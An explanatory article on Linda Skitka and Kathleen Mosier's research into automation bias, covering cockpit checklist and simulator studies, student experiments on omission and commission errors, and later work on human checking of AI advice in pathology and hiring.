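# Linda Skitka's research on automation bias and human oversight of AI

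## Linda Skitka and the idea of automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to use an automated aid's output as a shortcut instead of seeking out and weighing the available information. Such an aid monitors a situation and alerts a person or recommends an action, but leaves the decision to the person. Examples include fire warnings in cockpits and software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka named the tendency in the 1990s, in research on airline cockpits. Writers on medicine, weapons and artificial intelligence have since used the term, mostly to explain why a person who supervises a machine may fail to catch its mistakes.

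Skitka is a social psychologist and Distinguished Professor Emerita at the University of Illinois Chicago. Most of her work concerns justice and fairness, political reasoning, and moral conviction (the sense that an issue is a matter of right and wrong rather than taste). She was president of the International Society for Justice Research from 2006 to 2008. She studied automation with Mosier, of San Francisco State University, under a research agreement with NASA's Ames Research Center in California. *Automation*, her final report on that agreement, describes four years of joint work and presents five studies. Several of the explanations she and Mosier proposed come from research on how people behave in groups, which reflects her background in social psychology.

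### The cockpit problem

Early pilots flew by eye and by feel. Mosier (2009) recounts in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* that airmail pilots often followed railroad tracks, and that their planes carried one landing light angled downward so that they could follow the rails at night. Instruments gradually gave pilots inside the aircraft the information they had once looked for outside, first with an artificial horizon and then with warning systems, weather radar and a moving map. Eventually a crew could program a whole flight, from take-off to landing, into a flight management computer.

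This made it less important for pilots to judge heights and distances, and more important to check whether the displays agreed with one another and with what the aircraft should be doing. Mosier describes this as checking for coherence, and she traces many if not most errors of judgment in electronic cockpits to failures to do it. One of her examples is the Airbus A320 that crashed into mountains near Strasbourg. The pilots apparently intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. The autopilot was in another mode, in which the setting "–33" produced a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, and the crew did not notice the mismatch.

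Airlines and regulators had promoted automation because investigators attributed many accidents to human error. It seemed sensible to give computers more of the navigation, fuel calculations and fault monitoring. Skitka and Mosier suspected that the new aids would remove some human errors but create others that could not have occurred without the aids.

### The 1992 checklist study

Their starting point was a simulator study that Mosier had run with two NASA colleagues. Crash investigators had cited misuse of checklists in several recent accidents, and an electronic checklist that kept track of skipped items looked like a remedy. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) describes two versions that NASA installed in a flight simulator at Ames. One required the crew to acknowledge each item by hand. The other sensed which items were complete and marked them off automatically. A paper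 checklist served as the comparison. Twelve crews from a major airline flew a routine trip of four short legs.

Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, examined what crews did when they had to shut down an engine. As Skitka describes the incident, the automated monitoring indicated severe damage to one engine, while the traditional instruments pointed to the other. A crew that trusted the automation would shut down the better engine. By the usual account, 75% of the crews with the self-sensing checklist did so, compared with 25% of the crews with a paper checklist.

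Those two figures have been widely repeated, but the accounts differ slightly. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, write that 75% of pilots obeyed a checklist that wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not on fire. The trade publication Aviation Today gave the same percentages in 2000 but reported only that crews shut down "an engine", without saying it was the wrong one. It also credited the study to "other researchers", although Mosier was its first author and a co-author of the newer experiment that the article was about. Skitka's description supports the wrong-engine version. However, the percentages refer to crews, not individual pilots, which matters because there were so few crews.

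The engine decision probably came from the simulation that Degani and Palmer describe, since the two accounts share authors and checklists. If so, twelve crews were divided among three kinds of checklist, and an even split would put four crews in each group. The contrast would then be between three crews out of four and one out of four. Even if four of those eight crews would have chosen the wrong engine with any checklist, random assignment would put three or more of those four in the automated group about one time in four. The study was therefore a good reason for Mosier and Skitka to run experiments, but it can't be used to estimate how often pilots make this mistake. The usual retelling also omits the crews who had an electronic checklist that they acknowledged by hand. Their result would help show whether the errors came from the electronic display or from the checklist's automatic sensing.

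Most retellings omit that Mosier and colleagues also compared crews who performed the steps from memory with crews who worked from the list. They concluded that making the procedure more automatic, whether through automation or memorization, discourages crews from gathering information. A crew with a self-sensing checklist can read the aircraft's state from the checklist instead of the instruments, and a crew working from memory may not look at either. On this reading, the danger came from acting without looking, and a computer was only one of the things that could encourage that.

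### The 1996 chapter and its definitions

Mosier and Skitka built a general account on this in a 1996 book chapter, "Human Decision Makers and Automated Decision Aids: Made for Each Other?". It starts from a standard finding in the psychology of judgment, that people seldom collect and weigh all the evidence that bears on a decision. Instead they use heuristics, rules of thumb that save effort and usually give a good enough answer. An automated aid is a very attractive heuristic because its output is easy to see, takes no effort to consult and is nearly always right. People therefore come to use the aid in place of their own search for information, although its designers meant it to supplement that search.

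A crew that watches the gauges provides one check on the aircraft, and an automated aid should add a second. But if the crew stops watching because the aid is there, the aid is the only check left, and when it fails there is none. Relying on a source that is nearly always right is a reasonable habit, and Skitka compares the resulting mistakes with those that come from misusing any other heuristic.

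Mosier and Skitka divided the mistakes caused by automation bias into two kinds. An omission error is a failure to respond to a problem because the automated aid did not report it. For example, a writer might type "form" for "from" and leave it because the spell-checker did not underline it. A commission error is following an aid's wrong instruction without checking it, or despite contrary evidence. For example, the writer might accept the spell-checker's "correction" of a client's surname even though a business card on the desk shows the right spelling.

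The business card is essential to the example because, as Jovchevski and colleagues point out, the concept presupposes evidence against the aid that the person could have consulted. A pilot who follows a bad navigation instruction when every other instrument agrees with it has been unlucky rather than biased. They would also exclude errors by people whose workload left them no reasonable chance to check. This restriction is easy to forget when the term is used outside the laboratory. An experimenter can put accurate gauges beside the faulty aid, but in an ordinary workplace it may be unclear whether the person had anything to check against.

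The literature is less consistent about whether "automation bias" means the habit or the errors. The definition that Jovchevski and colleagues quote from a 1998 paper by Mosier, Skitka and others equates it with the errors. Skitka uses it both ways in her NASA report. It seems better to keep the term for the habit, because someone who never looks past the aid will be right whenever the aid is right, and counting errors won't reveal the habit until the aid fails.

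The definition of a commission error also covers two different failures. A person may not look at the gauges at all, or may see that they contradict the aid but give them too little weight, which psychologists call discounting. Jovchevski and colleagues call the first weak automation bias, which they regard as closer to negligence, and the second strong automation bias, which they regard as deference to the machine. An observer can't tell the two apart, since the pilot shuts down the wrong engine in both cases. Skitka considered it an open question which of them explained commission errors, and later designed studies to settle it.

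### Why people might defer to an aid

Mosier and Skitka proposed three causes. The one closest to the 1996 argument is saving mental effort. Psychologists have called people "cognitive misers", who put no more thought into a decision than they must, and an aid lets them put in less.

Another explanation is authority. People tend to comply with those they think are in charge or better informed, and they may see a computer that way. They then follow the aid, even when they can see contrary readings, because it seems more likely to be right than they are. Aviation Today added a variant, in which the pilot may lack confidence in himself without being especially impressed by the machine. A pilot who has not been following events closely may assume that he has missed something before he suspects a software fault.

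The remaining cause comes from social psychology. People who share a task tend to put in less effort than they would alone, an effect known as social loafing, and they feel less responsible for the outcome. This holds for mental as well as physical work. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people listed a quarter fewer uses for an everyday object in groups of three than on their own. Groups also made more than twice as many errors when spotting brief flashes on a screen, a task similar to watching gauges. Mosier and Skitka proposed that a person treats the aid as another member of the crew and therefore puts in less effort.

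That last step is a conjecture that needed its own evidence, because the members of Harkins and Szymanski's groups were all human. Unlike a colleague, a computer cannot take the blame for a missed warning, so it is not obvious that people feel less responsible when they work with one.

That evidence was useful because the three causes call for different remedies. If people are saving effort, making the gauges quicker to read should help. It should help much less if they have already read the gauges and trusted the computer over them, in which case they would need to learn how often the computer is wrong. If they have handed over responsibility, making them answer for the result is worth trying. The causes can also operate together. In a paper published in 2000, Skitka and her co-authors mainly favoured the effort explanation. As Jovchevski and colleagues summarise it, they attributed automation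 bias more to limits on how people process information than to a belief in the authority of computers.

### Automation bias and complacency

Researchers in human factors, who study how people work with equipment, already used the word "complacency" for something similar. Complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its actual failure rate warrants, whereas automation bias concerns the decisions a person makes. An operator who rarely checks the gauges of an unreliable system is complacent even if nothing breaks that week. A pilot who checks every gauge and then follows the computer even though all of them contradict it has made a commission error, but is not complacent.

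Omission errors are much harder to separate from complacency. Skitka attributes them to a loss of vigilance after people hand monitoring over to the machine, which is very close to the meaning of complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey, whose 2010 review Jovchevski and colleagues discuss, link the two even more closely, treating both as results of too much trust in automation.

Skitka's statement in the NASA report that automation bias "is not the result of a general tendency toward complacency" can mislead. By complacency she means a general slackness that would make people miss things with or without a computer. Her evidence is an experiment in which students with an aid missed more of the same events than students without one. This rules out general slackness, at least for omission errors. But the students with the aid may have been complacent about the aid, which is the usual meaning of the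 word in the human factors literature.

### The Aviation Today interview

Skitka discussed the research in a telephone interview with Aviation Today for its 2000 article, after she, Mosier and Mark Burdick of NASA Ames had published that experiment. "People like to take short cuts," she said, and "Changing the context changes the opportunity for error." She conceded that there were no quick and easy answers, but suggested that the most immediate step was to point out the likely errors to pilots during training. She also thought that some people might be more vigilant than others by temperament. The article's more dramatic passages, including a warning that the computer may be "a fallible god", are the magazine's own.

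The remark with the widest application is "You cannot program for every possible contingency." The magazine used it to argue that airlines could not do without pilots. It supports that conclusion but fits poorly with the rest of her findings. The pilot is there to handle situations the programmers did not foresee, but in those situations the aid is likely to be silent or wrong, and a pilot who has come to rely on it is less likely to notice. Keeping a person in the cockpit is therefore not enough unless that person keeps checking the instruments while the aid appears to be working.

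Skitka appears to have made no public statement about AI. She is relevant to the subject because others use her experiments.

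## How often people erred with an automated aid

The 1992 checklist study had too few crews to show how often an automated aid causes people to make mistakes. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tried to measure this in an experiment with students, published in 1999 as "Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?".

### The student experiment

In the experiment Skitka details in her NASA report, eighty undergraduates took part for course credit. Each sat alone at a computer running a NASA program that simulates the steering and monitoring tasks of flying an airliner. The screen had four parts. In one, students used a joystick to keep a symbol for their aircraft lined up with a circle that kept drifting. This tracking task never stopped and needed the most constant attention. In another, a pink square travelled across a map, and each time it touched a red or blue triangle (a "waypoint"), the student had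 to press the button of that colour, as if radioing a position.

The third part of the screen held gauges that occasionally moved into a red zone. If one gauge was in the red, the student was supposed to press that gauge's button, and if three were in the red at once, a reset button. If the student did nothing, the gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, so a student looking elsewhere could miss the event completely.

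The last part was reserved for the aid, which announced events and recommended what to do about them. Only half the students received its messages. After two five-minute practice runs, everyone completed eight "flights" of a little over eight minutes each. Together, the flights contained 100 events: 22 waypoints, 22 cases of three gauges in the red and 56 cases of one. The aid handled 88 events properly, gave no message for six, and gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted for the other six. Both kinds of failure were spread evenly over the three kinds of event.

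The experimenters told the students with the aid that it might miss events or misreport them, but that the other instruments were always accurate. The students therefore knew which source to believe if the two disagreed. Siding with the computer might have been reasonable if both sources had been fallible. When asked afterwards, all of the students correctly recalled that the gauges were accurate.

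Students with the automated aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid did not report, or 41%. Students without an aid missed an average of 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. The difference is much too large to be due to chance. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, or about 65%. These commission errors have no comparison figure, because students without an aid had no instructions to follow.

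Students varied widely around the 65% average. Skitka's breakdown corresponds to 39 students, of whom nine followed all six wrong instructions and ten followed two or fewer. If every student had a 65% chance of following each one, about three would have followed all six and about four would have followed two or fewer. So some students checked the aid fairly consistently, while others hardly checked it, or checked it and deferred to it anyway.

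On the six unreported events, students without an aid failed to respond 3% of the time, but any response counted as noticing, even pressing the wrong button. On the 88 ordinary events, where only a correct response counted, they failed about 18% of the time. The two sets of events were of the same kind for these students, since they had no aid, so wrong buttons probably explain much of the gap. The groups can still be compared on the unreported events because the same rule applied to both, but the 3% doesn't mean that people without an aid get 97% of these events right.

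Skitka's discussion misstates the accuracy of students with the aid on the same six events as 65%. They missed an average of 2.44 of the six, which implies 59%. The wrong figure may come from the results on commission errors, where students followed 65% of the wrong instructions. The catalogue abstract of Skitka's report repeats the mistake.

Both error rates were lower in a later experiment on crews, which used the same program with 144 students. The students missed 31% of the events the aid did not report and followed 54% of its wrong instructions. It seems safest to treat the 1999 percentages as rough.

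### Whether the aid was worth having

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented the error rates as cause for alarm about cockpit design. It did not mention that the students with the aid did better overall. They responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for the students without it.

Skitka reports those totals and the scores on the 88 events the aid handled properly. She does not report combined scores for the twelve failures or how much the aid helped and hurt performance, but both can be calculated from her averages.

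| Events | With the aid | Without the aid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 the aid handled properly | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
| 12 on which the aid failed | 5.64 | 11.83 | –6.19 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

If all errors are equally bad, the aid had a net benefit of about five events in a hundred. But errors are seldom equally bad. If an error made when the aid fails is *c* times as bad as an ordinary one, the net benefit is 11.18 – 6.19*c*, which reaches zero when *c* is about 1.8. Above that, the students would have been better off without the aid. This threshold is imprecise because the variation among students that Skitka reports gives the gain of 11.18 a margin of error of about 4.3 in either direction, which alone would put the threshold anywhere from 1.1 to 2.5.

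In a cockpit the ratio could easily be higher than that, since shutting down a healthy engine is much worse than making a radio call late. But the aid in the experiment failed on 12% of events, roughly once every five and a half minutes, and no airline would install an aid that unreliable. If it had failed on only 1% of events and the students had behaved the same way, an error at a failure would have had to be about 24 times as harmful as an ordinary error before the aid did net harm. People might well check a more reliable aid less, but even if they had erred every time it failed, the threshold would have been about 13. So the experiment can't show whether a particular aid does more harm than good. That depends on how often the aid fails and how harmful the resulting errors are, and someone has to find out both for the workplace in question.

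Of the loss of 6.19, about 2.3 came from events the aid failed to report and about 3.9 from its wrong instructions. Students with the aid noticed 3.56 of the six unreported events and resisted 2.08 of the six wrong instructions, which add up to the 5.64 in the table. The other group had no bad advice to resist on the six wrong-instruction events, and their total works out only if they received practically full marks on them. The totals also include the lenient scoring of unreported events, which probably makes little difference to the threshold because it raised both groups' scores.

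Skitka remarks that people "performed almost exactly at the level of reliability as the automation", which was right on 88 events out of 100. The match is a coincidence, because the students did not simply follow the aid. A student who always obeyed it and never looked at the gauges would have scored 88, all of it on events the aid handled properly. The actual students got about five of those events wrong but caught between five and six of the aid's 12 failures.

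The students with the aid could have done considerably better, scoring almost 95, if they had kept its help on the 88 events and matched the other group on the twelve failures. Skitka found no sign that their reduced vigilance was offset by better performance elsewhere, though the usual argument for automation is that it frees attention for other things. They were not significantly better at the tracking task, and they rated the work as equally difficult and reported putting in just as much effort.

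### What the students believed about the aid

The students made these errors even though, on average, they thought the aid was less reliable than it was. They estimated that it reported about 81% of events and that about 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure for both was 94%. Three of the forty described the aid as 100% reliable, but they also gave failure rates above zero when asked for an estimate.

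This is one of the more surprising results in the experiment, but it is weaker than it looks. The students gave their estimates at the end, after they had a chance to notice some of the failures, and they may have trusted the aid more while they were using it. A student could also know that the aid was wrong about a fifth of the time without knowing when it was wrong. To find out, the student had to look at the right gauge within a few seconds, with a joystick in one hand. The estimates do suggest that a general warning that "the system can make mistakes" is not enough, since these students had received one and seem to have believed it.

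Students' opinions of the aid varied, and Skitka compared them with the number of errors each student made. Her report contains a second slip here, because its text contradicts its table of correlations. According to the text, the students who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, and she calls the overall picture "somewhat contradictory". In the table, students who gave higher estimates of how often the aid gave a wrong instruction tended to make fewer errors, with correlations of –0.35 for omission errors and –0.44 for commission errors. (A correlation of –1 would be a perfect inverse relationship, and 0 no relationship.) The correlations with estimates of how often the aid missed an event were also negative but not statistically significant.

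The table is much more likely to be right. The questionnaire asked how often the aid failed, so a high answer meant low perceived reliability, and it would have been easy to reverse the direction when writing up the results. If the table is right, the contradiction also disappears. Students who thought the aid helped them respond more accurately also made more errors, as one would expect if trust in the aid leads to errors.

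Similarly, students who agreed that the aid allowed them to "off-load responsibility" made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). This partly supports Mosier and Skitka's proposal that people treat an aid like another crew member and make less effort themselves. But students completed the questionnaire after the session, so those who had stopped watching the gauges for whatever reason could truthfully have said that the aid let them off-load the job.

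### The airline pilots

The students had only ten minutes of practice, no training in cross-checking instruments, and nothing at stake beyond course credit, so their results may not apply to pilots. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had already studied professionals. *Automation Bias*, published in 1998, describes simulated flights in which pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, where computer screens replace most of the dials, had several opportunities to make automation-related errors.

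Aviation Today describes the pilot trials without naming the paper. It adds that the flights ran from Los Angeles to San Francisco and that the displays closely resembled those of a Boeing 747-400. The simulator reproduced only part of a pilot's job, but it was much closer to real work than a joystick and a few coloured buttons.

The pilots made omission errors on 55% of the occasions when they could have. This doesn't show that pilots are worse than students, who missed 41%, because the events were different. The experimenters varied how accountable the pilots were for their performance, but they seem to have had no group that flew without the automation, which is the comparison that makes the student result convincing. Pilots with conventional instruments might have missed some of the same problems.

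In the test for commission errors, the cockpit's alerting system announced an engine fire when there was none. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of an engine fire were available, and none of the evidence supported the warning. Aviation Today reports that "virtually all" the pilots shut down the engine, while Parasuraman and Manzey write in their 2010 review that all of them did.

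In a questionnaire after the flight, the pilots answered that the alerting system's message was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. By that standard, they were wrong to shut it down. Obeying a doubtful warning could otherwise be the cautious choice, because an airliner can keep flying with one engine shut down, while a real fire that the crew ignored might destroy it. People in a simulator also expect emergencies, which makes a fire warning easier to believe.

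Still, this was a single event presented to a small number of pilots. Nearly all of them made a commission error, which shows that trained professionals can do so, but we can't infer from this how often pilots follow false warnings in general. A less urgent warning, or one with more obvious contrary evidence, might have produced a very different figure.

### False memories of checking

When the pilots explained their decision afterwards, 67% remembered other signs of fire that had not been there, and used them to justify shutting down the engine. Mosier calls this "phantom memory" and reports that it also occurred in a later study. It may explain how the same people could act on the warning alone and then sincerely say that a warning alone was insufficient, since they thought they had seen other signs too.

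The finding is a problem for anyone who relies on people to report whether they checked. An investigator who interviewed these pilots would have been told that they had compared the warning with other instruments and found it correct. The interviews also would not have shown whether a pilot had never looked at the other instruments or had looked and misread them.

Mosier takes the false memories as evidence that experience can work against a pilot. Someone who has seen many coherent sets of readings comes to expect them, and may see what usually accompanies a fire warning instead of what is on the display. This is plausible, but the memories alone don't establish it, because a newly qualified pilot who had just shut down an engine would also have a motive to remember good reasons for doing so. Separating the two explanations would require comparing pilots of differing experience on the same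 event, and preferably asking some of them, before they decide, what they can see. At most, the result is a reason to doubt that experience protects people from automation bias.

### Accountability among the pilots

The experimenters set out to test whether making pilots accountable for their performance would change it, and they found no significant effect. Mosier and colleagues then analyzed the results another way and found that some pilots reported feeling accountable for their performance and their use of the automation, whatever the experimenters had told them. These pilots were more likely to check the automation against other indicators, and they made fewer errors.

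In her 2009 article, Mosier cites only the second of these results and suggests that accountability encourages more analytical thinking. The study does not support that very well. Conscientious pilots probably both feel more accountable and check their instruments more often, so the feeling may not cause the checking. The researchers also found the pattern after their planned comparison had failed, which makes it more likely to be a fluke.

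The failure to find an effect of accountability isn't conclusive either. The study had so few pilots that it could easily have missed a moderate effect, and people who fly passengers for a living may already feel about as accountable as an experimenter can make them. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability again in 2000 with students, who have less reason to feel that way about a computer task.

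## Why people make these errors and what reduces them

The program used in the student flight experiments recorded which buttons students pressed but not what they had seen. Skitka therefore could not tell whether students who followed wrong instructions had never looked at the gauges or had looked and believed the computer anyway. To find out, she ran three further studies in which participants could not avoid looking.

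### The scenario studies

Students read about an emergency in which a computer and gauges disagreed, and chose which to follow. In the first study, 70 students imagined flying an airliner when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. As in the 1992 checklist simulation, the computer reported a fire in one engine, while the gauges showed that engine running normally and the other one failing. Each student chose 18 times which engine to shut down. The experimenters varied how often the computer and the gauges were right (50%, 80% or 90% of the time) and whether the nearest airport was close or far.

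Skitka scored each choice as +1 if the student followed the computer and –1 if they followed the gauges. The two sources had the same range of reliabilities, so a student with no preference would average zero. The students averaged 0.01. In a second study, 69 students imagined a car whose computer and gauges disagreed about the oil pressure, and they averaged –0.01. In a third, 61 students imagined supervising a nuclear reactor and averaged 0.04.

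The students in the flight experiments knew that their gauges were always right. If they reasoned like the students in the scenarios, they would have followed any gauge they noticed contradicting the computer. They obeyed most of the computer's wrong instructions, so they presumably had not noticed the contradictions. Skitka concluded that commission errors, like omission errors, come mainly from a failure to check.

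An average of zero could conceal some students who strongly favored the computer and others who strongly favored the gauges. Scores in the airplane study did cluster around –0.33 and +0.33, which Skitka took as a sign that individuals differ in which source they prefer. The clusters are also consistent with a less worrying explanation, that students had a mild leaning but never let it override better evidence. The computer was more reliable in six of the 18 choices, the gauges were more reliable in another six, and the remaining six were ties. A student who always followed the more reliable source would score exactly +0.33 by choosing the computer in every tie, or –0.33 by choosing the gauges in every tie.

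The other two scenarios complicate her conclusion. In the airplane, both sources called for shutting down an engine. In the car and the reactor, one source called for action and the other indicated no problem, and students tended to follow the one that called for action. Converted into percentages, the reactor scores show that students shut the reactor down about 68% of the time when the computer recommended it and 69% when the gauges indicated a problem. The possible consequences also affected their decisions. They were more willing to stop the car in a safe neighborhood than in a dangerous one, and more willing to shut down the reactor if overheating could release radioactivity.

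This may be sensible, since a needless shutdown is much better than a radiation leak. But it matters for the flight experiments, where the aid's instructions always called for action and the gauges generally implied doing nothing or doing something else. A student who saw both and preferred to act would have made a commission error without especially trusting computers, though that would still be a form of discounting. The scenario studies therefore support a narrower conclusion than Skitka's, namely that people who know how reliable each source is don't discount evidence merely because a computer contradicts it. Outside such studies, people have to estimate each source's reliability themselves, and they may overestimate the computer's.

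### Looking without seeing

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) observed directly how people check an automated aid's diagnoses. They trained engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When a fault occurred, the aid displayed a diagnosis, which the student could accept or test against tank levels, flow rates and graphs. Each reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, so the researchers could log which readings each student opened.

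In the first experiment, 42 students worked with an aid and 14 without one. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Eighteen of the 42 students accepted the wrong diagnosis, whereas one of the 14 without an aid misidentified the same fault. Eleven of those 18 students had opened every reading they needed to reject the diagnosis, although Skitka's explanation predicts that most of them would have skipped that check.

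Judging by the timing of their clicks, students who caught the mistake spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right. Those who missed it went through the readings at their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues suspected that these students still carried out the steps of checking but no longer paid attention to what they opened.

They tested this in a second experiment with 88 students. They stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, then asked what the readings had shown. Of the 11 students who accepted the diagnosis, six had not opened all the necessary readings, and four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they showed. Only one knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he could not clearly explain why he had accepted its diagnosis. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four had trouble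 recalling what they had checked.

Eleven errors are a small sample, but they suggest Skitka was right that deliberate discounting is rare, at least when the evidence consists of clear instrument readings. They also show that people can open a reading without checking it, so an employer who audited those four students' click logs would have found nothing wrong.

Three of the four remembered a nitrogen flow as normal when it had been far too low. The flow would have been normal if the aid's diagnosis had been correct. Their error resembles that of the pilots who remembered signs of fire that had not been there, and it suggests that the students' expectations shaped the reading they reported. Manzey and colleagues favor inattention as the explanation. Because the students answered after they had decided, the experiment can't establish whether they misread the flow or misremembered it.

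### How much checking is enough

In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey argued that complacency and most automation bias both arise because people pay less attention to work that a machine seems to be handling well. How much their attention drops depends on the person, the situation and the system. Manzey and colleagues describe how this pattern could reinforce itself. Each time the aid is right, people trust it more and check it less, and they have no reason to check more until something goes wrong.

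Their own results only partly support this. Students trusted the aid more as it kept being right, but they still opened more than 90% of the necessary readings. In the first experiment, they mostly gave up readings that were useful but not essential. In the second, students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses in a row were no more likely to accept the wrong one than students who had seen five.

Calling someone complacent also implies that they should have checked more. Neville Moray, an engineering psychologist, objected that it can be rational to check a reliable system only rarely. A person with several things to watch has to neglect some of them, and should look least often at whatever seldom fails. They will occasionally miss a failure without having done anything wrong. If a check takes ten seconds and an aid is wrong once in a thousand times, checking every time takes nearly three hours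 for each mistake caught. That is well worth doing to catch an engine fire, but not to catch a typing error.

To answer Moray, researchers should compare people's checking with a norm instead of inferring complacency from a missed failure. Manzey and colleagues did this by working out in advance which readings would confirm or refute each diagnosis. Their norm defines a complete check but not how often a person should make one. In their experiments, they settled that by warning students to check diagnoses before ordering a repair. Many workplaces have no such rule, so it is hard to say that an employee there who checks only occasionally is biased. The students in Skitka's flight experiment are easier to judge, because their aid failed on 12% of events and a check took only a glance.

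A similar problem arises when people see contrary evidence and defer to the machine anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues call this strong automation bias and illustrate it with an experiment by Rosbach and others, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in samples, with and without advice from an AI system. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts adopted advice that contradicted their own assessment. This made 29 of the estimates better and 38 worse. Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38, or 7% of the assisted estimates, as automation bias.

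A skeptic could answer that an expert who is unsure of an estimate acts reasonably in deferring to a system with a good record. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive whenever it exceeds what the system's performance warrants, however unsure the person feels. They imagine a loan officer who knows that an AI system was trained on data from few people with irregular incomes, but lets it overrule his favorable view of such an applicant. The officer does seem biased, because he had a specific reason to distrust the system in this case. But nothing suggests that the pathologists had a comparable reason in the 38 cases and lacked one in the 29, so counting only the changes that turned out badly judges them by how the changes turned out and not by what they had reason to believe.

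The four students who opened the evidence without taking it in also don't clearly fit either the weak or the strong category. Still, the pathology experiment is a useful warning against extending Skitka's conclusion too far. The pathologists had only their own judgment to check the computer against, and people may give up their own judgment more easily than they would disregard an accurate gauge.

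Beliefs about computers may also matter more when the evidence is easy to see. Jovchevski and colleagues point out that in Skitka's earlier work, where students had all the relevant information readily available, a belief that computers are superior strongly predicted who would follow wrong advice. The relationship was weak in her 2000 accountability experiment, where students had to stay vigilant to notice the information.

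### Accountability for accuracy

For that experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick divided 181 students into five groups. One group was not accountable for its performance. The others expected to have to justify their overall performance, the accuracy of their decisions, the speed of their responses or their tracking with the joystick. Students accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors, but those accountable for speed or tracking did not.

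Accountability therefore seems to direct people's effort toward whatever they will have to justify, rather than make them more careful in general. A student who must answer for tracking has little reason to look away from the moving circle. By the same logic, an employer who holds staff accountable for how many cases they process should not expect them to check the computer more often. The experiment doesn't show whether the students had to expect questions about their accuracy, or whether being told to prioritize it would have been enough. It is also unclear whether accountability works on professionals, since Mosier and colleagues had found no significant effect when they imposed it on pilots.

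### A second person and better training

The later student experiment on crews tested several other remedies at once. Forty-eight students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, the "pilot" used the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The "co-pilot" helped watch the screen while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

Pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as individuals. Two people watching independently should have done much better. If each missed 31% of the events that the aid did not report (the average in this experiment), both would miss only about 10% of them. The experiment was large enough to detect a difference of that size. Perhaps the co-pilots were too busy with arithmetic, or perhaps each partner relied on the other to watch, as research on social loafing would predict. Either possibility is a concern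 for laws that require two people to confirm an AI system's output.

Skitka also varied the training. One group learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, while a second group learned that they had to. A third group also had to check, and learned what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. Half of all participants also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid.

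The "Verify" prompt had no effect. Students with ordinary training followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 for students ordered to verify and 2.59 for students taught about the errors. Skitka reports that the lesson about errors worked better than either alternative and that the order had no effect. The variation in scores she reports supports the lesson's advantage over ordinary training, but the 0.72 difference between the lesson and the order has a margin of error of nearly one in either direction. The lesson probably helped, but it may not have been much more effective than the order. Students who received the lesson still followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

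Training had no effect on omission errors. This is understandable, because people can catch an unreported event only by watching the gauges all the time, whereas a wrong instruction at least gives them an occasion to check. The abstract of a 1998 conference paper reports that training did reduce omission errors, but it is probably mistaken, since the detailed figures in the NASA report agree with Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's 2000 journal article.

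Professionals may be harder to help. A 2001 study of 48 pilots by Mosier, Skitka and others found no benefit from flying in crews or from training. But 48 pilots make only 24 crews, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Skitka also mentions that no pilots flew alone in the NASA simulation that accompanied her student experiment. If that was the study published in 2001, it could compare crews with single pilots only by using results from earlier flights.

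Letting people see the aid fail looks more promising. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, half the students encountered a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Only two of those 44 accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen the aid fail. The early failure sharply reduced students' trust, which slowly recovered as the aid kept giving correct diagnoses, but they continued to check almost everything.

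The students in Skitka's flight experiment encountered twelve failures but did not become nearly as careful as the students in the space capsule experiment. One reason may be that they often had no way of finding out that they had made a mistake. If they missed a gauge in the red, it returned to normal by itself after ten seconds. In the space capsule, a warning light stayed red until the student ordered the correct repair, so anyone who had accepted a wrong diagnosis soon found out.

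### Warnings and responsibility in hiring

In *Check the box!* (2023), Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues tested two simpler measures on people who used an AI-based dashboard to choose among job applicants. Some participants received only general information about the system. Others learned that it could make errors, or that they were responsible for the decision. Those who learned about possible errors checked more thoroughly and rated their own decisions more highly. Reminding participants of their responsibility did not increase checking.

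Participants who checked more tended to select more suitable applicants, but this is a correlation, and more diligent people might have chosen better anyway. Kupfer and colleagues also recommend showing users data in a less condensed form, because participants who saw a highly condensed summary spent less time on that part of the dashboard. But a shorter summary takes less time to read, so this is weak evidence that they were less careful.

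The students in the accountability experiment of 2000 expected to have to justify their accuracy to someone, while the participants in the hiring experiment learned only that the decision was theirs. This difference may explain why the finding about responsibility seems to conflict with the earlier result. An employer can tell people that they are responsible without asking them to explain a decision, and they may reasonably conclude that nobody will ask.

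## Automation bias in AI advice and in rules for human oversight

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experiments on people who receive advice from AI, including the hiring study by Kupfer and colleagues. The experiments appeared between 2015 and 2025 and had 19,774 participants, 9,000 of them in a single study of how people identify aircraft. Eleven of the experiments concern healthcare, and many of the others concern defense, finance, hiring or public administration.

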